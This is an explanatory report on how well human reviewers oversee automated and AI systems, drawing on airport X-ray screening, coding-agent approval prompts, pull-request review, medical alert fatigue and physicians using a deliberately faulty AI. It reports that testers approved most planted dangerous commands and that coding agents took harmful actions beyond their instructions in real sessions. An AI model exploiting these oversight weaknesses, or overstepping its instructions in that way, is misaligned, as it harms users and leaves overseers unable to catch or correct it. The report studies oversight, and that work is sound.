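The same formula shows that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as an automated system improves. If misses and false alarms are equally bad and *d′* is 2, an optimal reviewer catches 46% of errors when 10% of the system's outputs are wrong, 10% when 1% are wrong, and less than 1% when 0.1% are wrong. The number of errors missed per 1,000 outputs falls from 54 to 9 and then to 1, so the system still becomes safer, but almost all of the final safety comes from the AI. A reviewer who was useful for an early version may contribute almost nothing to a later one, even when fresh and conscientious.

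Real people probably adjust their criterion less than they should according to the formula. If the volunteers in the 2005 study raised false alarms on 7% of target-free images when half the images contained a target, their *d′* was about 3. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, they should then have missed about half the targets at 1% prevalence, but they missed 30%. The formula's assumption of equal widths is also a simplification. Buser notes that in X-ray images, impressions of bags with a threat vary more than impressions of harmless ones, which makes a strict criterion less damaging than in the example. But the formula also leaves out people's tendency to stop searching sooner when targets are rare, which lowers the catch rate further.

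### Planting false threats

Several obvious remedies have failed. Becker and colleagues recount that the prevalence effect persisted when researchers made people wait before answering, and when an eye tracker showed them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Asking people to pick out whatever most resembled a target eliminated the effect, but they then picked something in every harmless image too. When a follow-up study also asked whether the chosen item was a target, the effect came back. Results are mixed on whether having two people search each image helps.

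Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, and the only one that helped was inserting bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback after each answer. It also raised false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. We would expect this if the bursts had made people more willing to report a target.

Airports already do something similar with threat image projection, software that adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images of about 1–4% of real passengers' bags. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test. The software records each screener's catch rate, and under EU rules those who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found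 an average catch rate of 88% at one European airport.

Becker and colleagues tested the principle with students who searched for letters among similar shapes. In one of four experiments, each of two targets appeared in 10% of the ordinary images, and the researchers mixed 50 extra images with targets into 150 ordinary ones. The students' catch rate on the ordinary images rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, with almost no false alarms. The improvement did not depend on feedback, although students who received feedback did better overall. The researchers conclude that the extra targets work mainly by making targets seem more common.

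But the benefit was limited to the kinds of target that the researchers planted. When all the extra images contained a T, students became better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in another experiment suggested that this happened because students looked first at shapes that resembled the target they had seen most often in the extra images. They didn't inspect more of each image. Becker and colleagues warn that real threats may be too varied for planted ones to cover them all.

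There is less evidence from real workplaces. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that did not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. US performance data are classified, so outsiders cannot easily check how large the benefit is. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Two readers are a stricter comparison than one, so test images might still help where a second reader is too expensive.

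Planted threats can also be too easy to recognise, and screeners who learn to spot bad editing will score well without getting better at finding bombs. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of the airport's test images, and estimated that 34% of such images looked wrong. In some, a weapon appeared to pass through another object, and in others it lay where no attacker would put it. When the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, 65% of images looked wrong, compared with only 8% when it had added the threat to a bag.

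Buser compared the scores with the results of covert tests, in which people try to carry real threat items through the checkpoint, and concluded that the scores can still be a valid measure of a screener's ability to detect threats. A reasonably reliable score for one screener requires about 100 planted images, or between 2,500 and 10,000 bags if the software adds a threat to 1–4% of them. One test of programmers who supervise AI agents planted a single dangerous command in each coding session, so its results can show how the group performs but reveal little about any one programmer.

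Planting errors to measure how well reviewers check AI output also changes their catch rate. Suppose that 0.1% of an AI's outputs are wrong and an employer plants errors in another 5% for a week. If misses and false alarms are equally bad and *d′* is 2, the best catch rate during that week is about 32%, but it drops below 1% once the planting stops and reviewers adjust. The measured rate is a fair guide only if the employer keeps planting errors at the same frequency. The planted errors should also resemble the AI's real ones, which is easiest for mistakes that people have already noticed, so reviewers would get the least help with new kinds of error.

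## Approving a coding agent's commands

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming work by reading files, changing them and running commands. Most commands are routine, but a few can do lasting damage, such as deleting a database or publishing a password. The usual safeguard has been to make the agent ask the programmer first.

The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows what an approval request looks like. The programmer sees a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself ("npm test") and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The programmer can answer yes, no, or yes without being asked about similar commands again. The third option saves a rule that also applies to later sessions on the same project. Commands that only read information, such as listing the files in a folder, usually run without a request.

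### How users answer

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users click "yes" by reflex.

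The approval rate alone can't show that users are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve almost everything if dangerous requests are rare. Users probably also reject many harmless requests because they want the agent to do something else. The rise from 93% to 97% is ambiguous too, because people would approve more requests if they became careless or if the agent improved.

Claude Code can also draw up a plan and wait for approval before it edits anything. Users reject 39% of plans, 13 times the rate for single requests, so they evidently still read some of what they're shown. But rejecting a plan is often a normal part of the work. The option to reject is labeled "No, keep planning", and the programmer then explains what to change. Someone who rejects a plan because it uses the wrong software library might still miss one that would wipe a server.

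A plan also gives the programmer more information to judge by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes plans and previews of file changes as the most informative kinds of request. Most requests show only one line of raw command, the least informative kind. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026). Even an attentive programmer can't tell from that line whether the command is safe. In signal-detection terms, the request limits *d′*, and taking a break won't raise it.

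### Rules that stop the requests

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking for approval. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any command that started a general-purpose programming tool such as Python. Anthropic regards these two kinds of rule as practically equivalent, since a Python program can do almost anything, including delete files. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so the share of users with a very broad rule could be about 48% or about 24%.

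Sixty-two percent of users had also either switched approval requests off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with requests switched off. Similarly, OpenAI noticed that a "sizable minority" of internal users of its coding agent, Codex, allowed every command beginning with "python".

Careful review can't stop a dangerous command that the programmer never sees. If approval requests are off in a quarter of sessions, and dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, a reviewer who catches every dangerous command they see still stops only 75% of the total. The real loss of protection is probably smaller, because Anthropic tells users to turn requests off only in isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage, and some users presumably follow that advice.

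*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user had approved a request that did not make its effects clear. These reports can't show how common such damage is, since nobody files one when nothing goes wrong, but they do show that people turn off approval requests even where an agent can damage their files.

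### What programmers say they do

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle the approval requests they see. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default; respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. In a separate interview, one practitioner said that careful approval defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

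About 77% of the practitioners said they look more closely when the agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% when a request is unexpected. Skimming for risky requests is a sensible way to save time, provided risky commands stand out at a glance.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not seem to review its commands more carefully than other developers do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, about half of whom said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that chance could easily explain. Reviewing the code cannot make up for hasty approvals, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

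The survey also offers some evidence that ignorance of the risks isn't the only cause of careless approval. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long the developers had used agents. Hearing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless, and those who work most closely with agents may just hear about more of them. But if developers approved actions carelessly mainly because they believed agents were harmless, we would expect the better-informed ones to be more careful.

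### One dangerous command per session

None of these figures measures how often people catch dangerous commands. To measure that, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the request.

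The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated classifier, which can approve or block commands in place of the programmer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
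| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either of them could stop a command, the pair would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so adding the person gained about half a percentage point. In general,

combined catch rate = *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*

where *a* is the classifier's catch rate and *h* is the share of the classifier's misses that the person catches. Here, *h* was 6 out of 116, or about 5%.

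The testers did better on the commands that the classifier blocked, catching 137 of 937, or nearly 15%. At that rate, they would have caught about 17 of the commands it missed, rather than 6. The commands that got past the classifier therefore seem to have been harder for people too, which makes a person less useful as a backup to the classifier than the overall catch rate suggests.

Six extra catches in 1,053 sessions is about one in every 176, and every session in the study contained a dangerous command. If only one in 100 real sessions contained a dangerous command, people would have to answer requests in about 17,500 sessions to stop one that the classifier had missed. But a reviewer who caught half of the classifier's misses would raise the combined rate to 94.5%. Adding a reviewer can therefore be worthwhile, but only if they notice things the classifier doesn't.

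### Why testers caught less in longer sessions

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. The classifier's catch rate stayed the same. Tiredness would explain the testers' decline, but so would habituation and the rarity of dangerous commands. By the fiftieth harmless request, a tester has clicked "yes" dozens of times and has good reason to think dangerous commands are rare, which is when the prevalence effect sets in.

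Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the early and late results come from different people. Someone who clicks through requests without reading will reach the fiftieth request sooner than someone who reads each one. Unless the study set the position of the dangerous command at random and in advance, part of the fall from early to late results may reflect which testers got that far rather than a change in any individual tester.

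The fall in the catch rate explains little of the failure. If all the testers had matched the early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed 874. Most testers missed the command even when they had barely started. They may have brought the habit of approving from other work, seen no reason to protect a test environment, or not recognised the command as dangerous, and shorter sessions would not fix any of these problems.

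A follow-up study could separate the causes of the fall by comparing three remedies: a break halfway through, a change in how the requests look, and several dangerous commands per session instead of one.

### When overreach is common

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a smaller experiment in which people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unwanted actions and about 6% of the actions that the task required.

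In signal-detection terms, that is a *d′* of about 1.8. If Anthropic's testers were equally good at telling the two kinds of request apart but more reluctant to object, their 13.6% catch rate would imply that they rejected only about 0.2% of harmless requests. That is possible, but ordinary Claude Code users reject 3% of requests, so rarity probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Yan's participants also had other advantages. Each request described the action in plain language, the session took only minutes, and they didn't have to write code at the same time.

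Yan's other two groups suggest that seeing fewer requests may not be enough to make people review better. In one, a model approved eight of the required actions by itself, so the 44 participants saw only ten requests, seven of which were for unrequested actions. They blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than the people who saw all 18 requests. The 35 participants in the other group first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked them about.

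Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment, and the short sessions left little time for a habit to form. The results still matter for a common remedy, which is to confine the agent to a sandbox that blocks network access and changes to files outside the project. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the number of requests fell by 84% when the company did this. A sandbox limits the damage the agent can do even if nobody reads the requests, but Yan's results give little reason to expect people to read the remaining requests more carefully.

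### Would programmers do better on their own projects?

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the experiment supported a change the company was about to make to the product. An outside vendor recorded the answers, but the result also depends on which dangerous commands the test included. A different set might have been easier for people to recognise or harder for the classifier to catch. In a test Anthropic ran in March, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The 89% may therefore slightly overstate the classifier's performance, although 52 cases are too few to be sure.

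The testers also had less reason to be careful than programmers at work. The files weren't theirs, and approving the command had no consequences. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. It is unclear how many of the testers program for a living, because the announcement describes them as "professional testers" but the caption of its chart calls them "paid developers".

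Other features of the study should have helped the testers. They knew someone was evaluating them, the dangerous command was meant to be obvious, and they had none of the deadlines of a real job. These features could offset some of the missing motivation, but nobody knows by how much.

Even so, programmers protecting their own work would have to do far better than the testers to change the conclusion. If they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss about 59%. Willison, an independent blogger on AI tools, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

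### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from users who had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier.

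Users chose their own mode, so the comparison was not randomised. People who work on live databases may keep manual approval because their work is risky. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if the programmers reviewed commands well. Session length could distort the comparison in the opposite direction, because agents can work longer without interruption when the classifier is on, which gives them more opportunities to do harm.

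The percentages also refer only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged classifier sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be equally common per session in both modes. A model did the grading, and its errors in judging what users had asked for could widen or narrow the gap. The comparison suggests that people let seriously harmful actions through in real work as well as in tests, but it is much weaker evidence that switching to the classifier would cut such harm by more than half.

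### Human review for high stakes

Automated checks have since replaced approval requests as the default, at Anthropic from August 2026 and for new users of the rival coding tool Cursor, as Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on. In March, it had said that switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

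This advice comes from a company whose own testers missed 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so it makes sense only if people review a high-stakes change differently from an ordinary request. They might, since they know in advance that the change is risky and can set aside time to examine it. The practitioners who told Salerno and colleagues that they look harder at requests to write or delete would presumably agree.

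However, high stakes do not seem to guarantee careful review. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 respondents worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action in the survey, these developers reported approving without close review more often than the other respondents did. The survey can't show why, but they may use agents more heavily or rely on other safeguards.

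What the reviewer sees may matter more. Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check. But developers who inspect diffs may already be more careful. To find out, researchers could repeat the planted-command experiment and show half the programmers what each command would change before they answer.

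## When approval rates rise: tired reviewers or reasonable confidence?

The doubt about Claude Code's rising approval rate, which could reflect more careless users or a better agent, arises wherever reviewers become more approving.

In the notation used earlier, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the false-override rate,

share approved = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e*(1 − *c*)

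This share rises if the AI makes fewer errors, if the reviewer objects to fewer correct outputs, or if the reviewer misses more errors. Suppose that a reviewer approves 76% of an AI's outputs and later 82%:

| What changed | Share approved | Errors approved per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: *e* = 20%, *c* = 80%, *f* = 10% | 76% | 4 |
| The AI's error rate fell to about 11% | 82% | about 2 |
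| The false-override rate fell to 2.5% | 82% | 4 |
| The catch rate fell to 50% | 82% | 10 |

The approval log looks the same in the last three rows, but more than four times as many errors get through in the last row as in the second.

### Seven months of AI-written code

Programmers usually propose a change to shared software in a pull request, which somebody else reviews before the change is added to the main code. AI coding agents now submit pull requests too. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten. The reviews come from public projects and span 207 days between January and July 2025.

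On average, reviewers approved 30.5% of the pull requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second half. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.8% in the last tenth. The second increase is larger mainly because approval rose gradually, and the first and last tenths are further apart than the two halves. Approval rates rose for about half the reviewers and fell for 28%. Even in the last tenth, most reviews ended with a comment or a request for changes.

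The researchers expected that people who had stopped looking would also write emptier comments. They scored 10,104 comments on variety of vocabulary, information content, references to specific code, and whether they asked for something concrete. None of the four measures declined significantly. For example, 73% of comments in the first tenth asked for something concrete, compared with 71% in the last. The style of reviewers' comments changed over time, but in a different direction for each reviewer.

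This result is weaker evidence of careful reading than it may seem, because someone who approves a pull request without opening it leaves no comment to score. Comment quality can hold steady while reviewers approve more pull requests unread.

Yu had reached a gloomier conclusion from the same reviews three months earlier, with a partly different team. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) counted comments instead of scoring them. Between the first and last tenth of reviews, comments per review fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79, and the number of words fell by 28%. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. The team argued that habituation was a better explanation than trust, because people who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly.

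But reviewers mostly comment to object, and they have fewer objections when they approve. In the same analysis, the share of reviews that did not end in approval fell by a fifth, from 72.1% to 57.6%. If approvals came with no comments, the other reviews would have averaged 1.40 comments each at the start and 1.37 at the end. That assumption is extreme, since some approvals surely do come with comments, but it shows that the rise in approvals could account for nearly all of the fall in comments. In that case, comments would have fallen just as much whether or not the approvals were justified.

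The time to review is no more helpful. The median wait between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time in the queue, and nobody recorded how long reviewers spent reading.

### Did the agents get better?

The two papers rule out some explanations for the rise in approval. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects did not rise over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller either. When the researchers separated the number of reviews a person had done from the calendar date, approval rose with the number of reviews and hardly at all with the date.

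If the agents' updates had caused the rise, we would expect the date to matter more. The evidence is limited, though, because everyone gains experience over time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Even if experience was the cause, both of the main explanations remain possible. A reviewer could learn that an agent's unfamiliar style is harmless and stop objecting to good code, or could get used to clicking "approve". Reviewers may also have learned which jobs to give an agent.

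The dataset has no measure of whether the approved code was faulty, such as defects found after approval, which *Beyond Lexical Metrics* names as the cleanest test. The study is good evidence that reviewers' behaviour changed by a modest amount, but it doesn't show whether more bad code got through.

### Warnings that doctors dismiss

Hospitals have faced this puzzle for decades. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may interrupt with a warning about an allergy or a dangerous combination. The doctor can change the prescription or override the warning. Overriding it lets the prescription go ahead, much as approving an agent's command lets it run.

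Doctors override most warnings about drug combinations. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimated an average override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Estimates of how many overrides were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so doctors who override most warnings may be judging them well or badly.

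People in medicine call the problem alert fatigue, a name that, like approval fatigue, covers several causes. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate two of them in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive too much information to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, which resembles habituation, in which a warning loses its effect as people see it repeatedly. Removing useless warnings should help with overload, whereas changing a warning's appearance might help with desensitisation.

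The researchers used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians had received about 326,000 drug warnings and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccination that was due. Those who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, about 30% less for each extra reminder. Acceptance was also about 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients or visits a year made no detectable difference. This counts against tiredness from a heavy workload as the explanation, although yearly totals are a crude measure of tiredness.

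Ancker and colleagues read this as support for the overload explanation, but clinicians using their time sensibly could produce some of the same pattern. The typical clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If clinicians have time to act on only a fixed number per visit, an increase from 3.2 to 4.2 reminders would by itself lower the share they accept by 24%.

To test desensitisation, the researchers followed six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients increasingly said they had already had the vaccine elsewhere. This is weak evidence against desensitisation. None of the six was a drug warning, and the typical clinician already received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so clinicians may have stopped paying attention to reminders before the new ones arrived. They accepted under 1% of drug warnings,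 so that rate could hardly have fallen.

A later study, *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022), found signs of habit in how doctors responded to a new hospital warning about urinary catheters left in too long. The warning reappeared whenever a doctor opened the patient's record until someone acted on it. The 1,152 doctors dismissed 91.2% of the 66,049 warnings. Their average response time fell from 5.9 seconds the first time they saw one to 2.4 seconds by the sixtieth. The doctors closed more than 13% of the warnings in under a second, too quickly to have read them.

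However, those doctors didn't need to reread the text to know what it was about. The researchers also calculated each doctor's "habit strength" from past dismissals, so a doctor who kept dismissing the warning for a good reason would score as high as one who did so automatically. The two studies are compatible, since people can read less and still give the same answers. Ancker and colleagues measured how often people accepted a reminder, and Wang and colleagues also measured how quickly they responded.

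### When almost every warning is wrong

Recent research suggests that many overrides are reasonable. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, looked at all 101,492 drug allergy warnings at a large Alabama hospital in 2023. Doctors overrode 98.9% of them. The prescribed drug was the one listed as an allergy in only 9.7% of cases; the rest involved a related drug. In 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. A patient who has taken a drug safely since the allergy was recorded probably doesn't need protection from it.

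If doctors were weighing each case, though, we would expect them to override less often when the patient had no record of taking the drug. They overrode 98.8% of those warnings, almost exactly the same share, and 98.5% of warnings about potentially life-threatening reactions. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, suggest that similar override rates across types of warning point to fatigue, because they imply that people no longer tell important warnings from trivial ones. By that standard, the hospital's doctors had largely stopped distinguishing between warnings, even if most of their overrides were correct. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the doctors may have known things that the records did not contain, such as a patient's own account of taking the drug at home.

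A Japanese university hospital tried removing warnings that doctors found useless. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 150 doctors there, 55% of whom said they sometimes dismissed warnings without examining them, though only a quarter of those invited took part. The hospital dropped two types of warning, which together had caused about 13,000 interruptions a month. One of them discouraged prescriptions of seven or more drugs, and after its removal the share of such prescriptions rose by about half a percentage point. Ignoring these two warnings had evidently done little harm. The hospital removed them so that doctors would read the remaining ones more carefully, but the study didn't measure whether they did.

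### When it pays to check

Checking takes time, so there must be some error rate below which it isn't worth doing. If a check would find any error, a reviewer should check when

believed error rate × cost of a missed error > cost of checking

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works through an example in which an AI drafts a one-page brief with nine figures from company accounts. Checking each figure takes three minutes, or 27 minutes for all nine. A wrong figure that gets through takes ten hours, or 600 minutes, to deal with later. Checking all nine therefore saves time on average if the chance that the brief contains a wrong figure is above 27/600, or 4.5%.

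Suppose the reviewer believes 3% of briefs contain an error. The expected loss from not checking is 18 minutes per brief, less than the 27 minutes it takes to check, so the reviewer sensibly approves without looking. But if 30% of briefs really contain an error, the expected loss is 180 minutes, and skipping the check loses an average of 153 minutes per brief. The reviewer is reasoning soundly from a mistaken belief about the error rate, which neither rest nor a reminder to be careful would correct.

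The threshold also depends on how good the check is and who bears the losses from mistakes. For a reviewer who would find only 15% of the errors, the 27 minutes are worth spending only if they believe the error rate is above 30%. If the reviewer bears only a tenth of the loss from a missed error and colleagues or customers bear the rest, the reviewer's own threshold is 45%. An employer may then think the reviewer is careless when they are responding sensibly to the incentives.

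In practice people can check a little or a lot, and Lijo also models this choice. Suppose that finding an error takes *κ* minutes on average, and that the chance of still not having found it after *V* minutes is exp(−*V*/*κ*). The best time to spend is then

*V* = *κ* × ln(believed error rate / *e*₀)

where *e*₀ is *κ* divided by the difference between the cost of a missed error and the cost of repairing one that the reviewer finds. Below *e*₀, checking isn't worthwhile at all. With *κ* at 5 minutes, a missed error costing 600 and a repair costing 10, *e*₀ is about 0.85%.

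| True error rate | Believed error rate | Minutes spent checking | Drafts that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 17.8 | 0.85% |
| 3% | 3% | 6.3 | 0.85% |
| 30% | 3% | 6.3 | 8.5% |

As the AI improves from 30% errors to 3%, a well-informed reviewer cuts checking time by almost two thirds, and the share of errors that get through stays the same. Less effort is therefore not in itself a sign of habituation. *Habituation at the Gate* assumed it was when it treated trust and thorough inspection as going together. Checking time alone also can't distinguish the well-informed reviewer from the one with the false belief, because both spend 6.3 minutes, even though the latter lets through ten times as many errors.

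### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested the effect of a false belief about the error rate, but on AI reviewers rather than people. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up figures in the companies' filings, and its instructions stated the costs of checking and of missing an error. The true error rate was 30%. When the instructions gave this rate, the model looked up figures in all 40 briefs and no error got through. When they gave it as 3%, the model checked nothing in 29 of the 40, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

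The errors got through because the model didn't look for them. Whenever it looked up a figure that exposed an error, it corrected the error. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 briefs, the model called the 3% figure unverified but still checked nothing.

The experiment shows that a false error rate can cause this kind of failure in a system that follows the stated costs. Lijo says it is not direct evidence about people. Human reviewers seldom know either the error rate or the cost of a mistake, and they can get bored or form habits whatever they believe.

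### How much experience justifies confidence?

A reviewer can justify no longer checking drafts after enough careful checks without an error, but this takes longer than one might think. In Lijo's example, the threshold is an error rate of 4.5%. At that rate, the chance of 67 correct drafts in a row would be just under 5%, so about 67 careful checks without an error are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below the threshold. For a threshold of 0.85%, it takes about 350. Drafts that the reviewer approved without checking don't count, and neither do drafts of a different kind or from a different model.

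The median reviewer in the code study had done only 17 reviews. After 17 flawless pull requests, a reviewer could conclude only that the agent's error rate was probably below about 16%. That would justify skipping the check only if the harm from a missed fault was less than about six times the burden of checking. Reviewers may also know an agent's record from colleagues or published tests, and most reviewers clearly hadn't stopped checking. But few could have learned from their own reviews alone that an agent's code was safe to approve without reading it.

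### How to separate the explanations

A study of accounting software suggests that more detailed logs of reviewers' behaviour won't be enough. In *Knowing What You Know*, Sinha and Pandey (2026), who work for the company that makes the software, analysed 541,621 reviews in which bookkeepers confirmed or corrected an AI's entries. Among bookkeepers who seldom changed their minds, other reviewers left 99.2% of one group's corrections in place, but only 5.2% of another's. A score based on speed, consistency and rarely changing one's mind was slightly higher for the second group. Whether a correction lasts is an imperfect measure of whether it was right, since later reviewers can also be wrong, and it doesn't account for errors that a bookkeeper approved. Still, both very good and very bad reviewers evidently worked quickly and decisively.

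Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. This would show that performance had declined, but the cause could still be habit or a false belief. Finding the cause takes three measurements, repeated over several months. Planted errors, like the fake threats inserted into airport X-rays, show what share of errors reviewers catch. An independent audit of a random sample, including outputs that reviewers approved, gives the AI's true error rate. Reviewers' estimates of that rate, recorded before each session, show what they believed when they decided how much to check.

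| Catch rate | True error rate | Believed error rate | Likely explanation for more approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Any | Any | A better AI or fewer needless objections |
| Falling | Below the threshold | Below the threshold | Reasonable confidence |
| Falling | Above the threshold | Below the threshold | A false belief about the AI |
| Falling | Above the threshold | Above the threshold | Habit, tiredness or lack of time |

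Planted errors alone would not be enough to distinguish fatigue from reasonable confidence, because a reviewer with well-founded confidence also checks less and so misses more of them. An audit without the reviewers' estimates would show that checking was still worthwhile, but not whether the reviewers knew it.

The estimates are the hardest of the three to trust. People who approve out of habit may say that the AI is reliable because they have been approving its work. Researchers could avoid this problem by showing the audit results to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers and checking whether those who had underestimated the error rate then catch more planted errors than similar reviewers in the other half.

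## Physicians working with a faulty AI

A reviewer who has good reason to check less must still notice if the AI gets worse. A software fault, a change in the patient population or a cyberattack can make a reliable AI less accurate. In several recent experiments, researchers gave physicians an AI with deliberately planted mistakes, so the researchers knew exactly which answers the physicians should have rejected.

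### Forty heart sounds

Schlicker and colleagues asked 48 people to classify recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians and 11 were more experienced, some of them senior physicians. The researchers call them all physicians, and experience did not affect the results.

Each participant heard 40 recordings, half of them abnormal, and could replay them as often as they liked. The screen showed two graphs of each sound, and an AI gave its answer. In the instructions, the researchers said the AI was 96% accurate, but they had edited its answers by hand so that it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For those last ten, they also paired each sound with the graphs of a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

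Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half worked under cognitive forcing, which meant they answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Their initial answers also show how well they did without help.

The physicians' accuracy at recognising heart murmurs with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, when random guessing would score 50%. Accuracy without the AI did not decline significantly over the same 40 recordings, so tiredness is unlikely to explain the fall.

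Few of the 48 participants realised that the system had become less reliable. Afterwards, six (12.5%) mentioned this without being asked. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline, though the question itself may have prompted some of those answers.

### Two standards, block by block

No block met both standards of success, which are to beat the AI alone and to do no worse than unaided physicians.

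| Block | AI's accuracy | Physicians with the AI beat the AI alone? | At least as good as unaided physicians? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | No | Yes |
| 2 | 60% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 50% | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0% | Yes | No |

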